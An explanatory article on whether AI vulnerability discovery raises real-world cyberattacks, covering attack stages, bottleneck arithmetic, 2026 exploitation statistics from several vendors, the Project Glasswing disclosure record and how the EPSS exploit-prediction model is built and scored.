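# From AI vulnerability discovery to real-world harm: what limits cyberattacks

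## What lies between a software flaw and harm?

Some software mistakes let a person do things on a computer that its owner never meant to allow. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a flaw. A flaw can sit in a program for years without hurting anybody. Harm also takes an attacker who can use the flaw and a way to reach it, according to an overview by IEEE, the engineers' professional association. AI systems now find flaws in large numbers, so estimating the damage requires knowing what else an attacker needs and which of those things is hardest to get.

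### The basic terms

A hypothetical dental practice runs its appointments through a booking program. The programmers forgot a check, so a stranger on the internet can open patients' files without a password. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an exploit is the code or procedure used to take advantage of it. When the program's maker learns of the mistake, it writes a correction, called a patch, and the flaw normally gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record for each vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world publish these records so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The practice remains exposed until someone there installs the patch. The time between the patch's release and its installation is the patch gap, which can be long at a practice with no IT staff.

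A zero-day is a flaw that others know about or use before the software's maker has a fix. Once the fix is out, the flaw is an N-day for anyone who has not installed it, where N is the number of days since the flaw became public. An attacker who relies on N-days does not have to discover new flaws.

People use these terms more loosely than the example suggests. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, has well over a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and several cover weak office procedures as well as faulty code. Zero-day is even less consistently defined. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, gives three meanings each for zero-day vulnerability, zero-day exploit and zero-day attack. Depending on the meaning, the term applies only before the maker learns of the flaw, before a fix is released or before the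 flaw is made public. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires only a "previously unknown" vulnerability and doesn't specify to whom it was unknown. Two organisations can therefore count zero-days in the same year and get different totals without either making an error. The meaning based on the fix is the useful one for studying what limits attackers, because the dental practice has nothing to install until a fix exists.

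CERT/CC also uses the term "forever days" for flaws that stay open indefinitely, which attackers can use like N-days but without a time limit. The maker may have stopped supporting the product or gone out of business, or the owner may have chosen never to install the patch, which is more common with safety-critical and industrial equipment than with office computers.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose a criminal group learns of the flaw in the booking program and wants money. It has to choose targets, which means finding out who runs the program and which of them could pay. The next step, weaponisation, is to build an exploit that works across the different versions and settings of real installations, not just on a test machine. The exploit also has to reach the practice's server, and even a good exploit can't reach a server that isn't connected to the internet. If it gets through, the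 group has a foothold on one machine, known as initial access.

That machine may hold nothing worth stealing. The accounts and backups are often elsewhere, so the group has to move from one system to the next (lateral movement) and gain permissions it did not start with. It must also stay unnoticed for long enough, since an administrator who sees the intrusion can cut it off. Finally, it has to achieve its goal, which for this group means copying or locking the files, persuading the dentist to pay, and moving the money somewhere it can spend it.

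Real attacks skip steps. A thief with a stolen password needs no exploit, and a spy who wants one document on the first machine they break into needs no lateral movement. Staying unnoticed is a condition on most of the other steps and has no fixed place in the order.

Specialists mostly describe the steps between a flaw and harm using one of two sets of terms. The older is the kill chain, a term that *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, borrowed from American military targeting doctrine. The paper addresses attacks by patient, well-funded spies. It divides an intrusion into seven phases, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", and calls them a chain because a failure at any phase interrupts the whole. Its example is three intrusion attempts by the same adversary over seven months. In December the defenders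 block the delivery and, in doing so, discover a zero-day exploit against which they have no defence. In March the intruders send the same exploit in new packaging by a new route, and get past the defences that had worked in December. By June the defenders have protections at every phase from weaponisation to remote control. All three attempts fail because at least one protection holds each time.

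Hutchins and colleagues conclude that a new exploit is "but one change in a broader process", and that intruders waste it if they reuse tools that defenders already recognise. Zero-days discovered by AI would therefore do little for an attacker who gets caught at a later phase. But this argument assumes that the defender is watching, and the dentist, unlike Lockheed Martin, has no incident response team. It also assumes that intruders have to reuse tools to keep costs down, which could become less true if AI can write new ones cheaply.

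The newer vocabulary is ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the goals the techniques serve. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, and records a new entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Older accounts list 14 tactics because they predate a change recorded in MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), which split "Defense Evasion" into Stealth (looking normal) and Defense Impairment (breaking the tools that would raise the alarm). The split is useful for studying bottlenecks because an attacker may be good at one and bad at the other.

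The two vocabularies line up with the plain steps roughly as follows.

| Plain step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Build an exploit | Weaponization (in part) | Resource Development |
| Gain access and keep it | Delivery, Exploitation, Installation, Command and Control | Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Command and Control |
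| Move inside | Actions on Objectives (in part) | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement |
| Stay unnoticed | no phase of its own | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
| Achieve the goal | Actions on Objectives | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

Some of the stages match only loosely. In the kill chain, weaponization means packaging an existing exploit with a remote-control program, which is narrower than turning a known flaw into a working exploit. In ATT&CK, "discovery" means exploring the victim's network, not finding software flaws. Neither scheme has a stage for turning stolen data into money. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, which tries to forecast how AI will change the volume of attacks, includes such a stage at the end of its own list of steps, and its example of an email fraud against a company ends with money laundering.

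### What makes a step a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step in an attack whose difficulty limits how many attacks succeed, so making it easier would increase harm. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) defines the term slightly differently, as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker. The Google DeepMind researchers identified these stages by combining records of past breaches with experts' estimates of what each phase had cost in historical cases. They concede that the costs are subjective and depend on context.

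A step can be difficult without being the main limit on the number of attacks. Discovering a zero-day, for example, may take an expert months. But if most attackers use N-days or stolen passwords instead, making zero-days easier to find will not add many attacks.

Golden Gate Institute instead asks why attackers of a given kind carry out, say, 1,000 attacks a week and not 2,000. The cause could be a rate-limiting step, which gets steeply harder the more often attackers perform it, for instance because they run out of easy victims. It could also be what the institute calls a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as a police crackdown. On this model, AI significantly increases attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, no thermostatic effect operates, and the same advance does not help defenders as much. The institute's example of a limit that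 persists despite AI is the supply of easily hijacked machines and of profitable, unprotected victims for crude attacks that knock a website offline with a flood of traffic. AI does not do much to enlarge either supply.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker needs 30 days to find a flaw, 10 to build the exploit, 20 for the intrusion and 40 to cash out, or 100 days in total. If AI made finding flaws instant, each attack would still take 70 days, and the attacker could complete 100/70, or about 1.43, times as many attacks as before. In general, if the whole attack takes *T* days and one step takes *t*, eliminating that step multiplies the number of attacks by *T*/(*T* − *t*). Making discovery ten times faster would already give a factor of 1.37, so further progress on that step would add very little. Eliminating the 40 days of cashing out would do more, with a factor of 1.67.

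All this applies to an attacker who does one step at a time. Criminal groups can divide the work so that the steps run in parallel, as on an assembly line, and the slowest step determines the overall pace. With the same invented durations, the results are then quite different, depending on how many teams work at each step.

| How the attacker works | Attacks a year | Attacks a year with instant discovery | Change |
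|---|---|---|---|
| One crew, one step after another | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 times |
| Four teams, one for each step | 9.1 | 9.1 | none |
| One team each for discovery and exploits, two for intrusion, four for cashing out | 12.2 | 36.5 | 3 times |

A group with one team for each step completes an attack every 40 days because cashing out takes 40 days, so faster discovery only lengthens its queue of unused flaws. The better-staffed group can get through the later steps at a rate of one attack every 10 days. Its bottleneck is discovery, because it has to wait for flaws. Predicting how AI discovery will affect the number of attacks therefore requires knowing how attackers organise themselves, as well as how long each step takes.

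One discovery can also serve many attacks, because every dental practice with the same booking program has the same flaw. If a lone crew uses one exploit on 50 practices in turn, and each intrusion and payout takes 60 days, the 30 days of discovery are about 1% of the total. Eliminating them would barely speed up the crew. At that pace, 50 practices would take more than eight years, and most would presumably have installed the patch by then. A group that has automated the later steps and can hit all 50 in a week would benefit much more from faster discovery. Each additional flaw brings it another 50 victims, and the supply of flaws may be the only limit on its attacks.

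The factor of 1.4 also describes a single attacker, so it leaves out people who could not attack at all before. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "throughput uplift", which means more and faster attacks, from "capability uplift", which means that more people can mount sophisticated ones. They see the main danger in a collapse in the expertise, time and money needed at the most demanding stages, since those demands have confined complex attacks to well-resourced groups. If a hundred gangs already know how to extort a dentist and lack only a way in, free exploits could add a hundred attackers. Days are also a crude measure because attempts fail. A step that takes an afternoon but fails nine times in ten can limit an attacker more than a month-long step that always works.

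### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 AI discovery pushed up the number of published flaws. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record. By June FIRST, the international association of incident responders, expected a yearly total well above its original projection, mostly because of AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that AI in skilled hands was making attackers more likely to find and exploit flaws at scale, as reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. In July the security vendor ThreatDown (2026) said companies had six months to prepare before criminals would probably be able to buy models of the class of Anthropic's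 Claude Mythos, capable of finding and exploiting zero-days in every major operating system and browser. Others doubted that attacks would increase as fast as discovery. According to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, there was a realistic possibility that large AI-driven attacks would not surge immediately while only trusted users had access to such models. Participants in a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk. Exploitation did increase during the year, but the Google analysts whose figures Greig reported attributed this to the rapid weaponisation of high-risk flaws rather than a flood of new zero-days. They thought attackers might be finding AI more useful for turning published fixes into exploits than for discovering new flaws.

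## How many flaws are ever used in attacks?

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws in the CVE catalogue. Published estimates range from about one in 430 to about one in 17, mostly because analysts differ in what they count and how long they wait. The estimates are usually based on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps one such list, and the security company VulnCheck keeps a longer one.

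### The record for 2026

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the company added 495 entries to its list of exploited flaws between January and June. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of newly published CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of additions to new CVEs therefore fell to 1.4%, about half its peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

Many of the 495 flaws were old, and three in ten had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation, so this ratio is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers used.

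| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (evidence on or before the day of publication) | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

Because exploitation lags behind publication, a surge in new flaws at first lowers the ratio of exploited to published flaws, even if the new flaws are just as useful to attackers as the old ones. Suppose that 10,000 flaws are published every half-year and attackers eventually use 250 of them, 100 in the same half-year and 150 later. The ratio settles at 2.5%. If publication then doubles, attackers use 200 of the new flaws in the first half-year plus 150 older ones, and the ratio drops to 350 in 20,000, or 1.75%.

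Counting only early exploitation avoids this problem. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, grouped exploited flaws by the half-year in which their CVEs appeared. Roughly 200 of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If attackers had exploited the extra flaws at the earlier rate, the 45% increase in CVEs would have raised that count to about 280. The extra flaws therefore seem to have added almost nothing to first-month exploitation. This is better evidence than the falling ratio that discovery was not limiting attackers. Garrity calls the analysis early, since evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a CVE comes out.

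KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. Another tally, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. According to VulnCheck, the share of CVEs that had been exploited was still about 1.4%.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady, the number exploited rises as the total grows. Taken literally, the 1.4% figure means that about 1,400 of 100,222 flaws had been exploited by mid-November, up from 495 at the end of June, and that the monthly pace had more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that pools several catalogues, including VulnCheck's. It had only 674 listings for the first eight months of the year, so reaching 1,400 would have taken nearly 300 new ones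 a month from September. The November percentage is probably best treated as a rough figure, not as proof of a plateau or a jump.

### Google's count points the other way

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025, including eight zero-days, to 18 in 2026, including 11 zero-days, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

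Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited N-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. N-days therefore nearly tripled, though from a small base, and account for around 60% of the growth. The rise in zero-days is less certain because roughly half of it comes from August, which had 22, while the other seven months average between nine and ten.

The sharpest change was in the flaws that Google rates as high risk. Attackers used 28 of them in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in the group, told Greig that Google gives this rating to flaws whose exploitation has a notable direct impact, faces no major obstacles, and should work reliably and usually on a wide scale.

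VulnCheck's near-flat total and Google's rise are compatible if attackers shifted which flaws they used. VulnCheck's list is several times longer than Google's and includes many minor products. A third of its 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind ordinary websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. A few dozen more exploited flaws in widely used business software would barely change VulnCheck's total, yet they could cause most of the damage. The periods also differ, since VulnCheck's report stops in June and misses August's zero-days. For a threat model, the growth in high-risk exploitation deserves more weight than the total.

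### Why published rates range from 0.23% to 6%

Google's analysts found exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, by the security data firm Cyentia, puts the share at about 6%. VulnCheck's figure is 1.4%, but the three figures measure different things.

Cyentia examined how many of 237,687 CVEs, essentially the whole catalogue at the time, had ever shown exploitation activity. Some of those flaws had been public for decades. Attackers had at most eight months to exploit Google's 2026 flaws, and a few weeks for the ones from August. VulnCheck compares exploited flaws of any age with the CVEs of one half-year, so its numerator and denominator are different sets of flaws.

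The two companies must also accept different evidence or see different attacks, because waiting longer cannot fully explain the difference between their rates. VulnCheck's 495 flaws, at a ratio of 1.4%, imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year. Of those, 200, or about 0.6%, were exploited in their first month. Google waited longer than that for most of its flaws, yet its rate was less than half as high.

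Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue entries and CVE counts have grown partly because more flaws are recorded. Garrity's cohorts suggest that this change also increased listings of exploited flaws, although Zero Day Clock says it did not. Exploited CVEs rose significantly from 2024, just as three companies that specialise in WordPress security began issuing CVEs for its add-ons in bulk. A flaw without a CVE can't enter either count, even if attackers have used it for years.

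Lists also reflect where people look, so software that nobody monitors will look unexploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against its "canaries", real but deliberately vulnerable machines that it leaves on the internet as bait. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. The first reports of exploitation for the full 495 came from 79 sources. Patchstack, one of the WordPress specialists, was first most often, for 70 flaws, while CISA was first for 19.

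A new sensor can quickly change which flaws are known to be used in attacks, as *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) showed in December. OpenEMR is free software for running medical practices. VulnCheck issued a batch of CVEs for it on 8 November and set up sensors called canaries, which ran the program in seven countries. The first attacks landed the next day, and over 23 days the canaries recorded more than 1,000, aimed at eight flaws. None of the eight was on CISA's list, so without the canaries all of them might have been counted as unused.

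### What "exploited" hides

All of that OpenEMR traffic came from 12 internet addresses, and eight flaws were counted as exploited because of it. The recorded targets were decoys, so those attempts harmed no patients. A KEV entry means that somebody used the flaw at least once, but it doesn't include the number of victims.

According to Cyentia's data, attackers used most exploited flaws against very few organisations. Half of the exploited CVEs never appeared in more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. Since 6% of published flaws were exploited, fewer than three in every 1,000 published flaws became a widespread problem. If AI raised the number of exploited flaws in a half-year from 500 to 600, the increase itself would matter much less than whether any of the extra 100 became widespread.

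Exploitation also comes and goes. About a third of the activity goes dormant from time to time, according to Cyentia, and 38% of the attempts in its data targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. These are N-days in the extreme. (Why attackers leave so many newer flaws alone is a separate question, with a section of its own below.)

### How fast does exploitation follow?

Two widely quoted statistics seem to contradict each other. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the mean time-to-exploit at minus seven days. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, takes this to mean that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists. VulnCheck puts the median at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

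Mandiant measures the time to first use from the release of the patch and VulnCheck from the publication of the CVE, and the two events can be weeks apart. The result also depends on whether the average is a mean or a median. In an invented example, five flaws each have their patch and CVE released on the same day. Attackers first use one flaw 300 days before that day, another 80 days before it, and the others 80, 115 and 150 days after it. The mean is minus seven days and the median is 80 days. Both are correct, although attackers first used none of the five flaws a week before its patch.

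But VulnCheck's list could not give a mean of minus seven days. Even if every flaw had the shortest possible delay for its row in the table above, and those in the first row had a delay of zero, the average would be more than 260 days. To bring it down to minus seven, attackers would have had to use the 116 flaws in the first row more than three years before publication, on average. So Mandiant must be averaging over a different set of flaws, with far fewer old ones and presumably many zero-days.

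Other measurements differ. Cyentia's median was 139 days. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), while in VulnCheck's list only 39% of flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month. For a defender deciding how long a patch can wait, the most useful figure is the one whose sample resembles their own software, but all of these figures leave out the flaws that attackers never use.

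The drop from 120 to 80 days may be partly due to attackers working faster, perhaps with AI. It did not come from more zero-days, because the share of flaws exploited on or before publication day fell from 29% to 23% over the same period. Attackers also have more young flaws to choose from in a year with far more new CVEs, which would lower the median even if nobody worked any faster.

### Flaws that AI found

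To see whether attackers exploit AI-found flaws at a different rate, Garrity combined his own tracker of CVEs that credit Anthropic, which he began in April 2026, with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's collection of AI-assisted discoveries. Of the 1,061 flaws in the combined set, 14 (1.3%) were on VulnCheck's list, close to the general rate of 1.4%. Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

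The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, even if the 1,061 were a random sample of AI-found flaws, which they aren't. The 1.4% also includes exploitation of years-old flaws, while most AI-found flaws are recent. It might be fairer to compare against the 0.6% of new CVEs exploited in their first month. By that measure, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as others, though part of the gap would be because some of the 1,061 had been public for longer than a month.

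Google's analysts did find that the flaws they identified as likely AI discoveries differed in kind from the rest. Half of them allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs of their choice on the machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other flaws. The analysts rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. The AI-found flaws were therefore more serious on average, though only about 3% of each group were rated above medium. The analysts attributed much of the pattern to researchers pointing AI agents at critical infrastructure, so it may be weak evidence of what AI would find without that direction.

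An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's software for remote access to company computers. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Still, the analysts called exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

### The Project Glasswing record

The largest public record of AI discovery comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The program gives companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding's details. These fingerprints let the company prove later what it knew without revealing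 the details to attackers now.

In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. In VulnCheck's July report, Garrity traced 126 of them to published CVEs and knew of only one that had been exploited. He followed up in September with *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) extended the count to November.

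| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | over 1,650 |

By November, VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Two of them were on its list of exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck called the small number of fixes a "staggering failure".

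That verdict is too harsh. Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard that 5,087 flaws had been disclosed to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and that 629 of them had been patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 629 include every case where a patch appeared after the report, whereas VulnCheck counted only the 217 with the status "fixed". The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement.

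Even by Anthropic's count, only one in eight disclosed flaws has a patch. The constraint is the people needed to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000. The volunteers who maintain the software then have to check the reports again. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine still to assess. A raw count of findings therefore greatly overstates the supply of usable flaws.

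### Has AI discovery raised the number of attacks?

VulnCheck's July report judged the impact of AI discovery "real but modest". The record is too weak to conclude that AI discovery has not increased attacks at all.

Delay is the most obvious explanation. If Cyentia's median of 139 days still holds, half of the flaws published in mid-August 2026 that are ever attacked will first be attacked after New Year's Day. AI-found flaws can also take longer to become public. Until November, Anthropic allowed 90 days before publishing details, so a flaw it reported in September might stay private until December. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the wait to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, which should make more of them visible to both attackers and defenders. But delay can't explain why the number of flaws attacked within a month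 of publication stayed flat up to June. If the new flaws had given attackers many more to use, that number should have risen first.

Counts of exploited flaws also miss attacks that nobody notices. Sensors are best at recognising attempts to use known flaws, and they are most likely to miss a careful intruder with a new zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in its review of 2025 that its count may not include all zero-day exploitation and can change as investigators uncover past incidents. Garrity's sample includes only flaws that researchers reported and took credit for, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept secret. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first case it knew of in which attackers had a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The criminals were planning to use it on a mass scale.

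Defenders' successes also keep exploitation numbers low. Most of Glasswing's findings have never been made public, and attackers can't use a flaw they don't know about. Markovic noted that cloud companies often repair AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. A low exploitation rate among such flaws may mean that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them, rather than that attackers didn't want them. Some of the repairs must have closed holes that attackers would otherwise have found, so exploitation in 2026 would have been higher without AI discovery.

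This head start may not last. In June, VulnCheck noticed that some patches in the ledger were older than Anthropic's reports. It also noticed that the security company AISLE had found and fixed one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. By November the ledger had more than 1,650 duplicates. When several defenders keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools presumably can too. Seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic has disclosed to maintainers still lack a known patch.

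Finally, KEV lists count flaws, not attacks. A flaw gets one entry whether a gang uses it against one dental practice or 50. If AI lets criminals use the same few hundred flaws against ten times as many victims, the exploitation rate will not change.

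## What can exploit-prediction models forecast?

Defenders with thousands of open CVEs need to know which few of them attackers will use. FIRST publishes the best-known forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which updates every CVE's probability of exploitation daily. EPSS also helps researchers study bottlenecks, because it summarises years of evidence about which flaws attackers chose when building an exploit took skilled labour.

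### How EPSS produces a score

The score is the probability that somebody will observe at least one attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An attempt counts even if it fails or targets a machine that doesn't have the flaw, and a million attempts count the same as one.

The evidence of attempts comes from organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which describes the third version of EPSS, used data from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. F5 Labs has since begun contributing data. For every CVE and every day, the developers record whether any source reported an attempt, and they train the model to predict these yes-or-no labels. A "no" is weak evidence that no attempt occurred, since most of the detectors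 recognise only attacks for which someone has written a signature.

The model's inputs, or features, are facts about each flaw. Version 3 had 1,477 features, and more than a thousand of them identified the software's vendor. The others included the type of programming mistake, the words in the CVE description, the flaw's age, the number of references in its record, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published exploit code.

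The developers use XGBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees, to link features to labels. Each tree is a set of branching questions about the flaw, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The developers train the model on 12 months of data and test it on a later period so that it can't use information from the period it is supposed to predict.

After that, the existing model recalculates all scores every day from fresh features, so a score can rise when someone publishes an exploit. The developers retrain the model itself less often. A newly observed attack changes the labels for the next training but does not directly raise the flaw's score. FIRST explains that using recent attacks as a feature would leak its partners' commercial data. It would also teach the model to treat flaws without a recorded attack as safe, even though nobody may have been looking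 for attacks on them. FIRST therefore advises defenders to let any evidence of real exploitation override the score.

### The first version, by hand

The original model was small enough for a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, used 16 features to predict exploitation within 12 months of publication. Of the 25,159 CVEs in their data, 921 (3.7%) had evidence of it. The model adds up points for a flaw's features and converts the total *L* into a probability:

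*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

Every flaw starts with −6.18 points, which alone would give a probability of 0.2%. Being in a Microsoft product adds 2.44 points, published exploit code adds 1.50, and an exploit built into a ready-made attack tool adds another 2.00. For BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop software, all the points total 2.98, which gives a probability of 95%. Without the 3.50 points for exploit code, it would have been 37%.

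Jacobs and colleagues suggest using the model for this kind of "what if" question. But people tend to write exploits for flaws that already look useful, so the difference between 37% and 95% does not measure the effect of exploit code on attackers. In the 2019 data, attackers used 37% of the flaws that had a ready-made exploit, but they would not necessarily use 37% of all CVEs if AI wrote an exploit for each one.

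The second version, released in 2022, switched to XGBoost and 1,164 features. It also shortened the forecast to 30 days, which is closer to companies' patching schedules. The larger model had to run centrally, so users could no longer score a flaw that had no CVE.

### Precision, recall and severity

Suppose that attackers use 250 of 10,000 CVEs in a month, and that a model flags 500 in advance.

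| | Attackers use it | Attackers don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 175 | 325 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 9,425 | 9,500 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers use, here 175/500, or 35%. Recall is the share of used flaws that the model flagged, here 175/250, or 70%. The EPSS literature calls these measures efficiency and coverage. Flagging 500 CVEs at random would have caught 12 or 13 used flaws, so the model does 14 times better than chance. But it is wrong about 400 flaws, which makes its accuracy 96%, lower than the 97.5% accuracy of a useless model that flags nothing.

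Before EPSS, many organisations used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to choose what to patch. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, but not how likely it is to be attacked. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software, which is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. FIRST compared EPSS and CVSS on 139,473 CVEs. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in October 2023.

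| Rule | CVEs flagged | Attempts observed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS of 10% or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

Picking CVEs at random would have had a precision of 2.8%, so the CVSS rule was barely better than chance. It achieved high recall by flagging more than half of the list. In the 2023 paper, Jacobs and colleagues found that to reach 82% recall, a CVSS rule had to flag 58.1% of all CVEs, while EPSS had to flag only 7.3%.

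EPSS doesn't measure how bad an attack would be, so it can't replace CVSS for that purpose. The 2019 paper also warns against multiplying the two scores, because CVSS scores only rank severity, and an 8 isn't twice as severe as a 4.

### What a score of 0.633 means

Version 5 of EPSS has been public since June 2026. Empirical Security, which now builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

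The description fits the measure in the 2023 paper, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. To calculate it, researchers rank the flaws from the highest score to the lowest. For each flaw that attackers used, they work out the precision of the list down to that flaw, then average the results. If attackers used the flaws ranked first and fourth, the two precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A score of 0.633 therefore doesn't mean that 63% of predictions come true. A model that guesses at random has the same expected precision at every point in the list, so its score is the share of CVEs that drew attempts, which here was 2.5%, or about 8,000 of the 318,000 CVEs that version 5 covers.

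On data from December 2022, EPSS version 3 scored 0.779, version 2 0.429, version 1 0.300 and CVSS 0.051. Only scores from the same data can show which version is better, so version 5's lower score in 2026 does not mean it is worse than version 3. About 4% of CVEs drew attempts in the earlier test, and scores are usually lower when attempts are rarer. The labels had also changed, because version 4 added detections of malware and detections on individual computers, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

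A model can rank flaws well but give inaccurate probabilities, because halving every score would leave the ranking and the 0.633 unchanged. The developers therefore also check calibration. If a model is well calibrated, attackers go on to use about 20% of the flaws it scores at 20%. Version 3 was well calibrated when it came out, and version 5 refined the calibration further.

### From the next 30 days to the past

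EPSS looks ahead, but a threat modeller may also want to know how many flaws attackers have already used. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, proposed estimating this by combining a flaw's old EPSS scores. Their metric, LEV, takes one score for every 30 days since the flaw's first, and calculates the chance that at least one of those windows contained an attack:

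LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion. Twelve windows at 1% each give a LEV of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. One flaw in a WordPress add-on had a LEV of 70%, although no score in the calculation was above 16%.

Multiplying the scores in this way assumes independence, meaning that a month without attacks doesn't change the chance of attack in the next. If 100 flaws each score 1% every month and attackers use exactly one of them each month, the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the attackers use a different flaw each month, they will have used 12 after a year, close to LEV's estimate. But if they use the same flaw every month, they will have used one, and LEV's estimate will be eleven times too high.

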